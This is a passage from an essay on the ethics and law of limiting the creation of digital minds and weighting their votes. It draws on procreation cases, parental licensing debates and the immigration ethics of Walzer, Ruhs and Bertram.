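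The legal step in this argument is weaker than it looks. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942). Oklahoma law allowed the sterilisation of people convicted three times of certain felonies, and the state sought to sterilise a man convicted once of stealing chickens and twice of armed robbery. The law exempted embezzlers, so a clerk who repeatedly took more than 20 dollars from his employer's till could not be sterilised, but a stranger who repeatedly stole the same amount could.

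The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down because it treated people unequally for essentially the same crime. Since procreation was a basic civil right, the justices subjected the distinction to "strict scrutiny". But they said they were not re-examining the extent of a state's general power to regulate. The Chief Justice, who would have decided the case on other grounds, thought a state could stop people from passing on socially harmful tendencies after giving them a proper hearing. He relied on *Buck v. Bell*, a 1927 decision allowing compulsory sterilisation that hardly anyone would defend today.

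*Skinner* forbids arbitrary distinctions about who may reproduce, but it doesn't void every limit on reproduction. Under strict scrutiny as courts now apply it, a law can survive if it serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest. Preventing a sponsor from manufacturing an electoral majority would surely be a compelling interest. A total ban on digital reproduction would probably not be narrowly tailored, since a few descendants threaten nobody. A limit on numbers would have a better chance. Challengers could argue that the state should reduce the copies' votes instead, but if the copies are full citizens, that would infringe their right to vote, which is also fundamental.

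The justices also stressed that sterilisation is irreversible. A digital mind that doesn't get a permit this year can apply again, and if it never ages, it won't become too old to reproduce while it waits. Delay is a bigger problem for a human who wants a digital child, because she may not live long enough to raise it.

At least one American court has upheld a limit on having children. In *State v. Oakley* (2001), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a probation condition for a father of nine who had intentionally refused to pay child support. He couldn't have another child unless he showed that he could support it and was supporting the others. The majority called the condition narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2001). It expired with his probation, and he could have gone to prison instead, where he couldn't have had children at all. Three justices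 dissented. That summer, an Indiana court struck down a ban on further children for a woman whose neglected baby had died, because the ban did nothing to rehabilitate her.

*Oakley* is about a convicted man, so it gives only limited support for restricting minds that have done nothing wrong. It is more useful as a warning about bonds. Justice Bradley objected in dissent to putting a fundamental liberty on "a sliding scale of wealth". The majority replied that Wisconsin usually sets child support as a percentage of income, so any parent can comply. That defence does not apply to a fixed bond of 25,000 dollars, which a poor digital mind could never pay. A quota that gave every mind an equal claim to a permit would avoid this objection.

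### Limits on human parents

Some philosophers think that even human parents have only a conditional right to have children. LaFollette (1980), in *Licensing Parents*, argued that the state should license parents as it licenses drivers and doctors. He thought a society should regulate an activity if it can harm others, takes competence to do safely, and has a reasonably reliable test of that competence. He argued that parenting can do great harm and takes competence. To show that a test was possible, he cited a hospital questionnaire that put 20 per cent of the people interviewed in a high-risk group. A year later, serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as among the rest.

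On this view, people have a right to rear children only if they won't abuse or neglect them, so refusing a licence to someone who would violates no right. LaFollette also pointed out that we already investigate people who want to adopt. He meant to exclude only very bad parents, and would have accepted something milder, such as tax incentives for licensed parents, if it protected children equally well. He defended the idea again thirty years later in *Licensing parents revisited* (2010).

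Critics reply that the test would disqualify too many good parents. Suppose 2 per cent of applicants would seriously abuse a child, and a test identifies 80 per cent of them but wrongly fails 10 per cent of everyone else. Out of 1,000 applicants, it would disqualify 16 future abusers and 98 people who would not have seriously abused a child. Because abuse is rare, a somewhat better test would still have this problem. Matthew Liao objects more fundamentally that competent adults have a human right to parent their biological children without first proving themselves.

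In *Parental Licensing as Harm Reduction*, Shields (2020) finds neither objection decisive, because a child's interest in not being abused outweighs an adult's interest in being a parent. He worries much more about who would run the system. Australian authorities took Aboriginal children from their families, Canada put indigenous children in residential schools, and unmarried mothers in Ireland and Britain lost their babies to illegal adoptions. Shields expects a licensing scheme to discriminate in similar ways, but he thinks it might still be justified if it spared enough children from abuse.

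None of these writers discusses digital minds, and their arguments apply only in part. LaFollette's licence protects the child from its parent, so a kind and competent sponsor could qualify any number of times. A quota protects other voters and doesn't require predicting who will be a bad parent, which mostly avoids the problem of inaccurate tests. Shields's worry still applies, because officials who could refuse digital minds permission to reproduce might favour the obedient ones. This is a reason to give out permits by equal entitlement or lottery rather than by judging character.

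In *One child*, Sarah Conly (2016) argues that couples have no right to more than one child. Her argument is closer to the voting problem because it is about numbers. If people have a right to whatever a decent life requires, she says, that may include a child, but one is enough, just as a right to food isn't a right to lobster and champagne. If people instead have a right to live by their own values, that right ends where the harm to others becomes devastating. She thought that a population of 11.2 billion, which the UN then forecast for 2100, would be that harmful. Her argument is conditional on this danger, as the review *Sarah Conly, One Child* notes. The UN has since lowered its forecast by about a billion.

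A few million digital copies that vote alike can reverse a close election, and this danger doesn't depend on a disputed forecast about food and climate. But the case for restricting copies depends on who makes them. Sebo (2017), in *Review of "One Child"*, points out that no single birth makes a noticeable difference to the climate, so Conly needs the principle that a state may restrict people to prevent harm they cause only together. He finds that principle plausible but thinks she hasn't established it. A state doesn't need it to stop a sponsor that makes 4 million copies, because the sponsor does the harm alone. Refusing a digital mind that wants one descendant does require this more controversial principle, since one descendant harms nobody noticeably. A fair quota would therefore turn away the big sponsors first.

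A different criticism supports limiting votes instead. Magnusson (2016), in a review of *One child*, finds a limit of one child arbitrary because the damage a person does depends on how much that person consumes. If the state must coerce people, he would consider limiting frivolous consumption before something as deeply valued as having children, and he mentions another philosopher's suggestion of a One Flight Per Year policy. By the same reasoning, a state worried about too many votes should restrict votes rather than reproduction. But an equal vote, unlike a flight, isn't a luxury, so the state would be choosing between two things that people value deeply.

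In *Beyond the one-child policy*, Roche (2017) asks who would hold a right to one child when a child can have more than two genetic parents, and whether somebody who contributes 1 per cent of a child's DNA would still have a right to 49 per cent of a child. Digital minds would make this problem much worse, since a sponsor could blend traits from thousands of people. Requiring one whole permit for each new mind would solve it, and the mind's parents could settle among themselves who supplied which part of the permit.

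Conly's idea of a small guaranteed right also works well for minds that never die. Suppose a country starts with a million digital minds, and every mind, including each new one, gets the same number of permits once in its life. With two permits each, every generation is twice the size of the last, and the population reaches about 2 billion after ten rounds. With one permit each, every generation is the same size, and the population reaches 11 million. With half a permit each, so that two minds must pool theirs, every generation is half the size of the last, and the population never reaches 2 million. A country could therefore promise every pair of digital minds a descendant and still know the maximum population, provided it limited firms and other human sponsors separately.

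### Babies from garden waste

To test whether limits on creating digital minds are discriminatory, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could reproduce as fast, using a biochemical reactor that turns garden debris into a baby every few minutes. At one every five minutes, a single machine would make about 105,000 babies a year. Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would restrict the rate of reproduction, perhaps with bonds or a quota of permits, to keep the welfare system solvent. They argue, as they do about vote-splitting, that a limit we would accept for humans may be acceptable for digital minds.

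The limit on babies is hard to dispute, because nobody could feed or love 105,000 children a year, and a government that allowed it would fail both the children and the taxpayers. But two features of the story make this limit easier to accept than a limit on digital minds. First, babies are helpless, whereas a copied accountant can start work the same afternoon, so the cost of support may not be a good reason to limit copies. Second, everyone in the story seems to have the machine, so the majority that passes the law restricts itself, whereas a human majority in a country with few digital minds would mostly restrict others.

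For a fairer test, suppose that for some biological reason the machine works only for a minority descended from one village. A law limiting everyone to one machine-made baby a year still seems reasonable, even though in practice it restricts only the villagers, but a law forbidding villagers to have children at all would be outrageous. So a group's unusual ability can justify a rule about using that ability, but not a rule that singles out the group.

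Shulman and Bostrom want any arrangement to respect two principles:

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** a mind's moral status doesn't depend on what it runs on. A brain and a computer that work in the same way and feel the same things count equally.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** a mind's origin doesn't affect its moral status either. A copy counts as much as somebody who was born, provided the two are otherwise alike.

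The principles, if read strictly, rule out very little here, because they concern moral status and a law could restrict somebody's reproduction without assigning her a lower one. Bostrom and Shulman accept that digital minds may need different rules on reproduction from otherwise equivalent biological minds, because digital minds are easier to copy. They add that the principles may need narrowing to keep the arrangement politically feasible and broadly acceptable. This qualification is worrying because a human majority might find almost any restriction on digital minds acceptable.

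A stricter reading would require the law to treat similar acts the same way, whoever performs them. A rule based on the speed of reproduction could pass this test, but it would have to cover a human who scans his brain and runs a thousand emulations of himself, and exempt two digital minds who spend eighteen years raising one child. A rule that required permits only for digital minds would fail, because it would use substrate as a proxy for speed. That proxy would be fairly accurate, but anti-discrimination law forbids many generalisations that are also fairly accurate.

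### Limiting births to hold down a vote

The two-thirds quota described earlier limits the number of digital minds so that humans keep a fixed share of the electorate. If a government limited the births of an ethnic minority so that it could never win an election, almost everyone would condemn it. In *Skinner*, the Supreme Court warned that the power to sterilise could make groups "inimical to the dominant group" disappear.

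The Genocide Convention of 1948 lists five acts that can amount to genocide, and one is "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group". The act counts only if whoever commits it intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Even if a court accepted that digital minds were such a group, an ordinary quota on creating them would lack that intent, because a country that admits 100 million digital minds with full votes isn't trying to destroy them.

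A permanent ban on new digital minds would come closer. If existing minds were lost to accidents and hardware failures and nobody could replace them, the group would eventually die out. A legislature that wanted this would have the intent that the Convention describes. How a limit is enforced also matters. Conly rules out enforcing hers by forced abortion or sterilisation, because people keep their right to bodily integrity even if they have no right to a second child. The equivalent for a digital mind would be editing it to remove its wish or ability to reproduce, whereas a state can refuse a permit without editing any mind.

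But a policy can be unjust even if it falls far short of genocide. The Amish have long doubled in number about every twenty years, and if this continued they would eventually outvote everyone else. Few people think this would entitle the rest of the country to cap Amish births. People would have generations to argue with the Amish, marry them or join them, and many Amish children might leave. Copies that double every week grow about a thousand times as fast, and a sponsor can choose them for their politics. Those differences justify limiting sudden, uniform growth, but not keeping a group in the minority permanently.

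A cap on growth would reflect that difference. Suppose a country has a constant 200 million human voters and allows new digital minds to enlarge the electorate by 1 per cent a year. That is 2 million minds in the first year, with ceilings to stop any one sponsor or original from supplying them all. Digital minds would reach a third of the electorate after about 41 years, when a two-thirds quota would stop them. Under the cap on growth, their share would keep rising and reach half after about 70 years.

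Many people would find that prospect alarming, but anyone who wants to prevent it has to argue instead that humans are entitled to stay in charge. Shulman and Bostrom consider one such argument, that a community may favour its own members over outsiders, as states do when they spend more on their own poor than on poorer foreigners. They reply that this argument wouldn't exclude digital minds who had become part of the community by working as administrators, advisers or assistants. Humans might have closer ties to them than to strangers on the other side of the world. This reply would be very hard to reject after humans and digital minds had lived together for seventy years.

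A quota that permanently fixes the human share does resemble condemned birth policies, but a limit on how fast digital minds can be created resembles them much less if it applies to everyone and leaves the eventual balance open. Digital minds with full votes could also campaign to loosen the limit, which an excluded minority can't do, though they would lose at first.

### Whether strict control is slavery

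Some opponents of control object not only to quotas but also to keeping digital minds obedient to humans and tied to present human values, which they consider a lot like slavery. Each human generation is free to change the culture it inherits, and they see no reason to deny digital minds the same freedom. They also think such control would be a mistake for humans, because they believe human culture is drifting in ways that will make it die out. In their view, free creation of digital minds, with plenty of competition among them, would restore the pressure that keeps cultures healthy.

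The charge of slavery is fair when minds are designed to be servile or rewritten when their opinions change, but it doesn't apply to a limit on their numbers. Slavery is control over people who exist, and a digital mind under a quota could choose its work, keep its wages, reject human culture entirely and vote for whomever it liked. Humans can't make a hundred copies of themselves either, and nobody considers them slaves for that reason.

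The argument about competition is even weaker as a defence of digital minds' freedom. Competition would favour whichever minds multiplied fastest, and those might well be the compliant workers that Bostrom and Shulman worry about. A worker who asked for higher wages would compete with a million copies of one who didn't. A quota would make digital workers scarcer, giving each a better chance of refusing a bad job.

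## The comparison with immigration: fewer entrants or fewer rights

Governments already face a similar choice about foreign workers. They can admit a few and treat them almost as citizens, or admit many and withhold some of their rights. Philosophers and economists have argued about this for decades. The work discussed here is about human migrants, so applying its arguments to digital minds goes beyond what the writers claimed.

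### Walzer on guest workers

The political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Membership*, a chapter of his book *Spheres of Justice* (1983), defends a country's right to decide whom it lets in. He compares countries to clubs, whose members choose new members but can't stop anyone from leaving. He thinks people couldn't keep up a distinctive common life without some control over admission. But he limits the right, since a country should help strangers in urgent need when the burden is small, and can hardly justify sending refugees back to be killed.

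A country has much less discretion over the people it has let in. Walzer's main example is the guest workers whom countries such as Switzerland and West Germany recruited for jobs their own citizens didn't want. In the early 1970s, a typical guest worker came for a fixed period on a contract with one employer, had to leave if he lost the job, and couldn't vote. Walzer writes that "a band of citizen-tyrants" ruled these workers, as citizens had ruled the resident foreigners of ancient Athens. The state shaped the workers' daily lives without consulting them. Employers could exploit them partly because the workers couldn't vote or organise to defend themselves.

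Guest workers agreed to these terms, and many came back for another contract. Walzer replies that agreeing once is enough for a sale but not for a democratic government, which keeps changing the rules and so needs the continuing consent of everyone who lives under them. He accepts that a country may make workers wait and meet some qualifications before they can vote, provided that every worker can eventually become a citizen. If voters don't want new citizens, he argues, they must get the work done without foreign labour.

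For digital minds, this favours limits on creation. A country could restrict how many minds sponsors make, but it would eventually have to offer each of them an equal vote. Vote-splitting fails this test because a copy with a hundredth of a vote may never get a full one. A cut-off date also fails. A waiting period could pass, but the usual reason for making immigrants wait is that they need time to learn how the country works, and a copy of a citizen already knows that.

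The right to refuse new members also looks stronger for creation than for immigration. Walzer limits this right mainly for the sake of people in need, and a mind that hasn't been created has no needs.

### What Ruhs measured

In *The Rights of Migrant Workers*, the opening chapter of *The Price of Rights* (2013), Martin Ruhs argues that rich countries respond to equal rights for migrant workers by admitting fewer of them, a drawback that human-rights advocates overlook. His evidence comes from *Openness, Skills and Rights* (Ruhs 2011), which compares the immigration rules of 104 programmes for admitting foreign workers in 46 countries, 34 high-income and 12 middle-income, as they stood in 2009.

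Each programme got two scores. The openness score combined 12 indicators, such as whether the programme had a quota, whether applicants needed a job offer, and whether employers first had to look for a local worker. The rights score covered 23 rights adapted from a UN convention on migrant workers: five civil and political, five economic, five social, five residence and three family rights. Ruhs scored every indicator from 0 to 1 and added them up with equal weights, so openness ran from 0 to 12 and rights from 0 to 23. The scores measure what the law said, not how employers behaved or how many workers came.

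Ruhs found no significant link between openness and the overall rights score across all 104 programmes. But in the 71 programmes run by the richest countries (incomes above $20,000 a head), greater openness went with fewer rights. The correlation was −0.34 for programmes open to medium-skilled workers, −0.40 for high-skilled workers and −0.35 for very highly skilled workers. The trade-off was most consistent for social rights, such as unemployment benefits and pensions.

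The correlations are modest, and Ruhs warns that they don't prove causation. For programmes open to low-skilled workers, the correlation with the overall rights score wasn't significant. This is awkward for his argument, because he thinks these workers face the tightest restrictions and would gain most from moving.

In *Labour migration*, the philosopher Christopher Bertram (2020) adds that much of the evidence for a trade-off comes from undemocratic places such as the Gulf states and Singapore. Ruhs's checks partly support this. When he left out the Gulf states, the trade-off between openness and the right to join a trade union disappeared, but the trade-off between openness and social rights remained in programmes for skilled workers.

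The data provide little evidence about voting. Political rights were not linked to openness across the 71 programmes, but they were negatively linked to it among temporary programmes for skilled workers. Ruhs counted only the right to vote in local and regional elections, because he said no country lets migrants vote nationally before they become citizens, though New Zealand lets permanent residents do so. So the study can't show whether voters would admit more people if they could withhold the national vote from them.

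For digital minds, simple arithmetic is enough to show a trade-off between how many there are and how much each one's vote counts. Suppose human voters will accept at most 100 million digital votes in total. If each mind has a voting weight of *w*, the country can have at most 100 million/*w* digital minds. That is 100 million minds with full votes or 10 billion with a hundredth of a vote each.

### Which rights can wait

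Ruhs concludes that rich countries may restrict four rights in order to admit more workers: free choice of employment, equal access to means-tested benefits, bringing one's family, and permanent residence and citizenship. He accepts a restriction only if there is evidence that the right imposes a cost on the country and that restricting it would lead the country to admit more workers. The restriction should last about four years, after which the worker either gets access to permanent residence or has to leave. Workers must also be free to quit the programme at any time.

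In *Rethinking International Legal Standards for the Protection of Migrant Workers*, Ruhs proposes a short list of core rights that every country should protect, including the right to keep one's own identity documents, equal access to the courts and equal employment conditions. He hopes more countries will accept this list than have accepted the UN convention on migrant workers' rights, which no high-income country had ratified by 2016.

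His case depends on how much migrants gain. Millions of people choose to work abroad with restricted rights because they can earn far more there, and their governments often support them. India, for example, has opposed rules requiring equal pay for its workers abroad and local workers, because those rules would keep many Indians out. Dissent's *Equal Rights for Foreign Resident Workers?* describes more than 150,000 Filipino domestic workers in Hong Kong who could renew their contracts indefinitely but couldn't apply for permanent residence. According to the article, this caused many injustices, but the standard liberal remedy of equal rights probably wouldn't serve the women's interests.

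Since the right to vote in national elections usually comes with citizenship, Ruhs would let a country withhold it from migrants for at least their first few years. A permanent weight limit of a hundredth of a vote would break his time limit. A four-year wait would respect it, but 10 billion digital minds would then get full votes in the fifth year.

The country could instead require the minds to leave after four years, as Ruhs allows for migrants. Having to leave would be hard on migrants, but they can go home, usually with some savings. A digital mind may have no home to go to, and if no other country would run it, it would be switched off. Replacing the workers every four years could then mean regularly killing them.

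Digital minds also lack an ally because they have no home country. Walzer suggests that host countries could sign treaties with guest workers' home countries, which would bargain for their citizens' rights. Bauböck and Ruhs (2023) similarly want migrants, home countries and host countries to be fairly represented when governments negotiate and run temporary migration programmes. No government would naturally speak for a mind that a company was about to create. A legislature could appoint a guardian to do it, but the guardian would answer to the same voters who wanted the cheap labour.

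### Whether voters can blame their own attitudes

Egalitarian critics object that Ruhs treats voters' reluctance as a fact of nature. Bertram (2019), in *The Openness-Rights Trade-off in Labour Migration, Claims to Membership, and Justice*, imagines a misanthrope in a warm castle and a hiker freezing at the gate. The misanthrope knows he ought to let her in, but only the prospect of making her his servant and abusing her can motivate him to do it. She agrees to his terms because she would otherwise die. An onlooker might well be relieved that she got in, but the misanthrope can't say that morality required him to abuse her, since he could have let her in without doing so.

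Bertram argues that a democratic electorate is in the same position. Voters who could admit poor migrants on equal terms can't cite their own unwillingness as the reason migrants must have fewer rights. *Guest Workers*, a chapter in a book on the ethics of immigration, similarly argues that Germany could have had all the benefits of Turkish workers' labour and still given political rights to those who stayed long enough.

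Joseph Carens, perhaps the best-known egalitarian writer on migration, grants for most of *Immigration and Citizenship* (BBVA OpenMind) that states may control who enters. According to a review of his book *The Ethics of Immigration* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he still thinks temporary workers should have the same rights at work as citizens. He also holds that people who live in a country long enough become members of its society and so have a claim to citizenship.

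Bertram reports that Carens answers the trade-off with a dilemma. If rich states have no duty to make the world more just, they can't use that goal to excuse taking away migrants' rights. If they do have that duty, they must fulfil it without taking away those rights, because they can. Carens has conceded that insisting on nearly equal rights would in practice keep many temporary workers out, but he would blame the states that refused to admit them.

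These replies are strong against Ruhs. They are weaker for digital minds, because they assume that voters could choose both openness and equality. A rich country could give citizenship to many more migrants and still have elections that no employer controlled. It couldn't do the same with 10 billion copies, since whoever made the copies would choose the government. Voters who refuse them full votes needn't be prejudiced at all. (If the ceiling were far lower than fair elections required, because people disliked living alongside digital minds, Bertram's reply would apply again.)

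Carens's dilemma changes in the same way. If nobody has a duty to create happy minds, a legislature can't justify reducing digital minds' votes by pointing to the good lives they have. If there is such a duty, the legislature might have to reduce their votes or give up fair elections to fulfil it. So the trade-off Ruhs describes is harder to avoid for digital minds than for the people he wrote about.

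But even an unavoidable trade-off can leave a society badly divided. Bertram discusses the economist Dani Rodrik's plan to give foreigners work visas of up to five years, for no more than 3 per cent of a country's labour force. He finds it hard to say that the plan wrongs any individual, assuming that states may control immigration. But the plan would create a permanent group with lower status, even though its members would keep changing. He isn't very troubled by this at 3 per cent, but he worries about larger shares, such as those in the Gulf. Foreigners make up 90 per cent of the labour force in the United Arab Emirates, according to Ruhs.

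Giving a large digital population reduced votes would be even more lopsided. If there were 200 million human voters and 10 billion digital minds with a hundredth of a vote each, humans would be about 2 per cent of the population and hold two thirds of the votes. The digital minds would have some say, unlike Walzer's guest workers, but a small hereditary minority would still govern everyone else.

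Short contracts wouldn't remove the problem. Sager argues in *Political rights, republican freedom, and temporary workers* that even temporary residents need political rights, because without those rights they are exposed to domination, meaning power over them that they can't check. A copy made for a single tax season would be more exposed than a seasonal worker if its sponsor could decide when it died.

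### People left outside and minds never made

Ruhs's best argument for reduced rights is that requiring equal rights helps the migrants who are admitted at the expense of other poor people who are then kept out. Suppose a country will admit either 100,000 workers with full rights or 300,000 with reduced rights, and each would earn 3,000 dollars a year at home and 20,000 dollars abroad. If campaigners win full rights for everyone admitted, 200,000 people stay at home and each earn 17,000 dollars a year less than they would have abroad. These people exist and know what they are missing, and many would gladly have accepted fewer rights.

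A quota might allow 100 million digital minds with full votes, while a weight limit might allow 10 billion with a hundredth of a vote each. The quota leaves 9.9 billion minds uncreated, but a mind that never exists has no complaint, so the quota has no equivalent of the workers left at home. Every mind created under the weight limit would have a complaint, since it would live for years with much less than an equal say. So if only the interests of people who exist at some time count, the comparison that supports Ruhs's argument about migrants counts against the same argument about digital minds.

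The quota would still disadvantage some real people, including employers, customers and would-be parents. But Ruhs's argument was attractive because the people who gave up rights also got most of the benefit. If the new minds have reduced votes while sponsors and customers get most of the benefit, the arrangement looks much more like the guest-worker system that Walzer condemned.

The appeal to consent also fails. A migrant can compare a job abroad with life at home and decide that the wages are worth the lost rights. In work that Bertram discusses, the philosopher Kieran Oberman argues that such a choice could justify even permanent exclusion from citizenship if states were entitled to refuse entry. Bertram replies that the law protects people even in marriages and jobs they freely entered. He adds that a state can change the terms after a migrant has moved, as EU citizens in Britain found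 after the Brexit vote. A new digital mind is worse placed than these migrants because it cannot consider the terms until it is already living under them.

This changes if additional good lives are valuable in themselves. The 9.9 billion lives given up then count as a loss, as the workers left at home did, and the argument for reduced votes is stronger than it was for migrants. A migrant gains only the difference between her life before and after moving. If moving raises her well-being from 6 to 8, on a scale where 0 is a life barely worth living, the world is better by 2. Creating a mind with a well-being of 8 would make it better by 8. So someone who accepts Ruhs's reasoning about migrants needn't accept it about digital minds unless they also think that creating happy beings does good.

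For digital minds that already exist, Ruhs's argument works much as it does for humans. A mind that runs in one country and asks to move to another is a migrant, and refusing it may leave it worse off. If its owner is about to delete it, it is more like a refugee. Walzer thought that in extreme cases the claim of refugees who had already arrived was almost impossible to deny, though he admitted he couldn't say how many a country must take. He was writing about humans, so he didn't have to consider that someone might create millions of refugees.

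### Who chooses the newcomers' politics

A sponsor of digital minds can determine in advance how they will vote by choosing whom to copy. Immigrants form their own opinions before they arrive. Those from one country may lean towards one party, but they also disagree with each other, and their children often disagree with them. A German factory that recruited a Turkish welder in 1970 needed his skills and had no reason to ask how he would vote if he ever became a citizen.

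Walzer makes a related distinction between immigration and birth. He says a government that encourages or discourages births can change the size of the population but not its character, because nobody knows who the unborn will be. Trying to shape the population by deciding which groups may have children would take unacceptable coercion. With immigrants, a country can ask what sort of people it is admitting. A digital child that starts out knowing very little would be hard to predict, like a human child. A copy is easier to predict than any immigrant, since its sponsor can interview the original.

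This makes control over admission more important than it was in Walzer's argument. He holds that the community as a whole must decide whom to admit, and that no group of members may decide for the rest. A sponsor who creates 4 million like-minded voters makes that decision alone. Walzer wanted full citizenship for guest workers to prevent some residents from ruling over others. But if a country promises a full vote to every digital mind and doesn't limit who can make them, a few sponsors could rule everyone, including the minds they made. A country that accepts Walzer's demand therefore also has to restrict creation.

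One might go further and say that a made-to-order voter has no claim to a vote, because the vote belongs to the sponsor. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, defended property qualifications for voters in much the same way, arguing that very poor people would vote as somebody else told them to. The secret ballot later dealt with much of this worry, since a servant could promise her vote to her master and then vote as she liked. It wouldn't help with a mind whose sponsor had built in loyalty to a party, because that mind would vote the sponsor's way in private too.

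Full citizenship would achieve much less of what Walzer wanted if it were given to such a mind. Guest workers could vote against the people who exploited them, but this mind would probably vote for its exploiters. Still, it would be as subject to the law as anyone else, and taking away its vote would penalise it for what its sponsor did. An ordinary copy of a party chairman has a much stronger case for a full vote, because it can still change its mind. So it is better to restrict the sponsors, through the ban on built-in loyalty and the ceiling on copies of each original, than to take votes from the minds they make.

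Walzer's account is less helpful on whether a government may choose new minds for their opinions. He thinks a country may favour refugees who share its political ideals. But a refugee whom one country turns away for her politics keeps her opinions and may take them elsewhere, while a digital mind that never gets a licence never holds any. This is one more reason not to make licences depend on what a new mind would believe.

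## Minds created without permission

Some sponsors will create a digital mind even after being refused a licence, whether for votes, profit or companionship. The unlicensed mind exists because of a crime but may have done nothing wrong itself, and its interests are as strong as those of a licensed mind. Legislators therefore still have to decide how much an unlicensed mind's vote should count, a question that limiting creation seemed to let them avoid.

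A commenter on *Ideas wanted* thought this made licensing hopeless, because anyone rich enough to run copies would probably want some. In a system with one vote per copy, unlicensed copies might then become a huge majority without votes. The only other outcome the commenter saw was that a government required to give full rights to every existing copy would brutally repress an illegal underworld of them. The commenter compared licences to copyright, another artificial restriction on copying software, and thought enforcing licences would end free software and open hardware. Another commenter added that denying illegal copies the same rights as others would result in slavery.

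Both outcomes are possible, but the prediction of huge numbers assumes that enforcement mostly fails. An unlicensed mind is harder to hide than a pirated film because it needs hardware for as long as it runs and may ask for help. Hidden minds also couldn't vote, because a sponsor would have to put them on the electoral roll, so a hidden population would consist mostly of workers and companions. The commenter considered only full rights and permanent exclusion, but a legislature could choose something in between.

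### Five million copies a week before an election

Suppose 200 million humans are about to split 51 to 49. A week before polling day, a billionaire who supports the losing party makes 5 million unlicensed copies of its chairman, with his agreement. If they all vote for the party at full weight, it wins by 1 million votes instead of losing by 4 million. The table shows how many votes the copies would add under six possible responses, assuming that none of them changes its mind:

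| Response | Votes added next week | Votes added in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Full vote | 5 million | 5 million |
| A tenth of a vote each | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Vote suspended for eight years | 0 | 5 million |
| Billionaire's own rights pass to the copies | 0 | 0 |
| Copies paused for eight years | 0 | 5 million |
| Copies deleted | 0 | 0 |

Giving the copies full votes is best for them, but it also gives the billionaire what he wanted. The threat of prison might not deter him, because the government he put in office could pardon him.

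If each copy had a tenth of a vote, they wouldn't change this result, but the billionaire could have made 50 million of them instead. A fixed fraction makes each vote more expensive without limiting how many he can get. The fraction also lasts for life, so a copy that left the party decades ago would still have only a tenth of a vote. Making the whole batch share one vote would limit the total, but each copy would have only a five-millionth of a vote.

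Suspending the copies' votes is easier on them than removing their votes permanently. Missing the first election need not be a penalty, since many US states close voter registration to everyone some weeks before polling day. A longer suspension, like a waiting period, makes the billionaire pay to run the copies in the meantime. At 1,000 dollars a year each, eight years would cost him 40 billion dollars. At 10 dollars a year, however, it would cost 400 million, which is less than a US presidential campaign can spend. If the copies earned their own living, it would cost him nothing, so a patient sponsor might think the wait worthwhile.

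In the fourth response, another commenter on *Ideas wanted* proposed that anyone who makes an illegal copy should have their legal rights, including their property, transferred to the copy. The commenter admitted that this wouldn't help if the sponsor designed a servile mind, which would presumably hand everything back. Replies in the thread raised two more problems. An emulation that copies itself has no reason to care more about the original than about the copy, so it might not mind the transfer. And if it makes a hundred copies, a hundredth of its property may be too little for each to live on.

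A billionaire who made copies of somebody else would mind sharing his property with them. If he had 10 billion dollars and made 5 million copies, each would get 2,000 dollars, which would earn 80 dollars a year at 4 per cent. That would support a mind that cost 10 dollars a year to run, but not one that cost 1,000. Taking his property for the copies' benefit is a good idea, but limiting them to a share of his one vote would permanently leave them with almost no voting power.

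Pausing a mind means storing it and running it again later. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers of today's most advanced AIs keep enough information to reconstruct them, so that somebody could one day revive them and improve their lives. They suggest spending perhaps 0.1 per cent of the budget on this. A state that suddenly had to support 5 million minds could also pause them for a while. An eight-year pause would seem like an instant to the minds. It would matter little to a week-old copy, but a mind that had lived illegally for twenty years could lose its friends and its job. Pausing also takes away a firm's illegal workers, so it deters commercial sponsors better than suspending the vote does. But suspending the vote protects elections just as well and lets the minds get on with their lives. Pausing should therefore be used only in an emergency or when the mind chooses it, and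 always with a date for waking up, because a pause without one is very close to deletion.

Deleting the copies would kill 5 million beings for what the billionaire did. If an exact copy is the same person as the original, a week-old copy might lose only a week of memories, because the chairman would live on. That argument wouldn't apply to a copy that had lived apart from him for years. Deletion would also deter this sponsor little more than suspending the copies' votes, since he may have planned to delete them after the election anyway. Worse, the threat of deletion would give unlicensed minds a strong reason to hide and no reason to report their sponsors, and a government could delete opponents by declaring them unlicensed.

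### Whether the copies should pay for the crime

Bostrom and Shulman address minds created without permission in a single clause. They hold that copies produced by illegal mass-replication may have the same moral status as similar minds with a different origin and still face limits on their political power. The limits are meant to reduce the incentive to make such copies and to mitigate the consequences. Bostrom and Shulman don't say how severe the limits should be or how long they should last.

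The first reason conflicts with the principle that children shouldn't suffer for what their parents did. American courts have applied this principle to children whose births or presence the law was trying to discourage. None of these cases concerns digital minds or the vote, but their arguments are similar enough to be useful.

In *Levy v. Louisiana* (1968), five children sought damages from a doctor and an insurance company for the death of their mother, who had brought them up. Louisiana's courts dismissed the claim because she hadn't been married, and said that this rule discouraged births outside marriage. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that the children were not "nonpersons" and that nothing they had done was relevant to the harm to their mother. It added that a child born outside marriage has to pay taxes and serve in the army, and so should have the rights that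 go with those duties. A digital mind created without a license could make the same argument if it had to pay taxes.

The second case is the US Supreme Court's *Plyler v. Doe* (1982). A Texas law of 1975 withheld state money for teaching children who weren't in the country legally, and let school districts turn them away. The district in Tyler charged them 1,000 dollars to attend, according to Forum Together (2026). By five votes to four, the justices struck the law down. They accepted that adults who enter a country illegally should bear the consequences, but their children could control neither their parents' conduct nor their own status. Quoting an earlier decision, they called penalising a child "an ineffectual—as well as unjust—way of deterring the parent". They also feared that the country's millions of illegal immigrants would become a permanent caste, whom employers wanted for cheap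 labour and the law denied ordinary benefits. (The ruling still binds the states, though PolicyRisk describes the current political challenge to it as the most direct so far.)

It was fair to call the Texas law ineffective. The trial court had found that it didn't keep illegal immigrants out, and the justices thought a ban on employing them would work better. The same criticism applies much less to suspending copies' votes, at least when the sponsor's aim is political. The billionaire made the copies for their votes, so he gains nothing if they can't vote. But if a firm copies its best accountant, suspending the copies' votes deters it no more than school fees deterred the parents in Texas.

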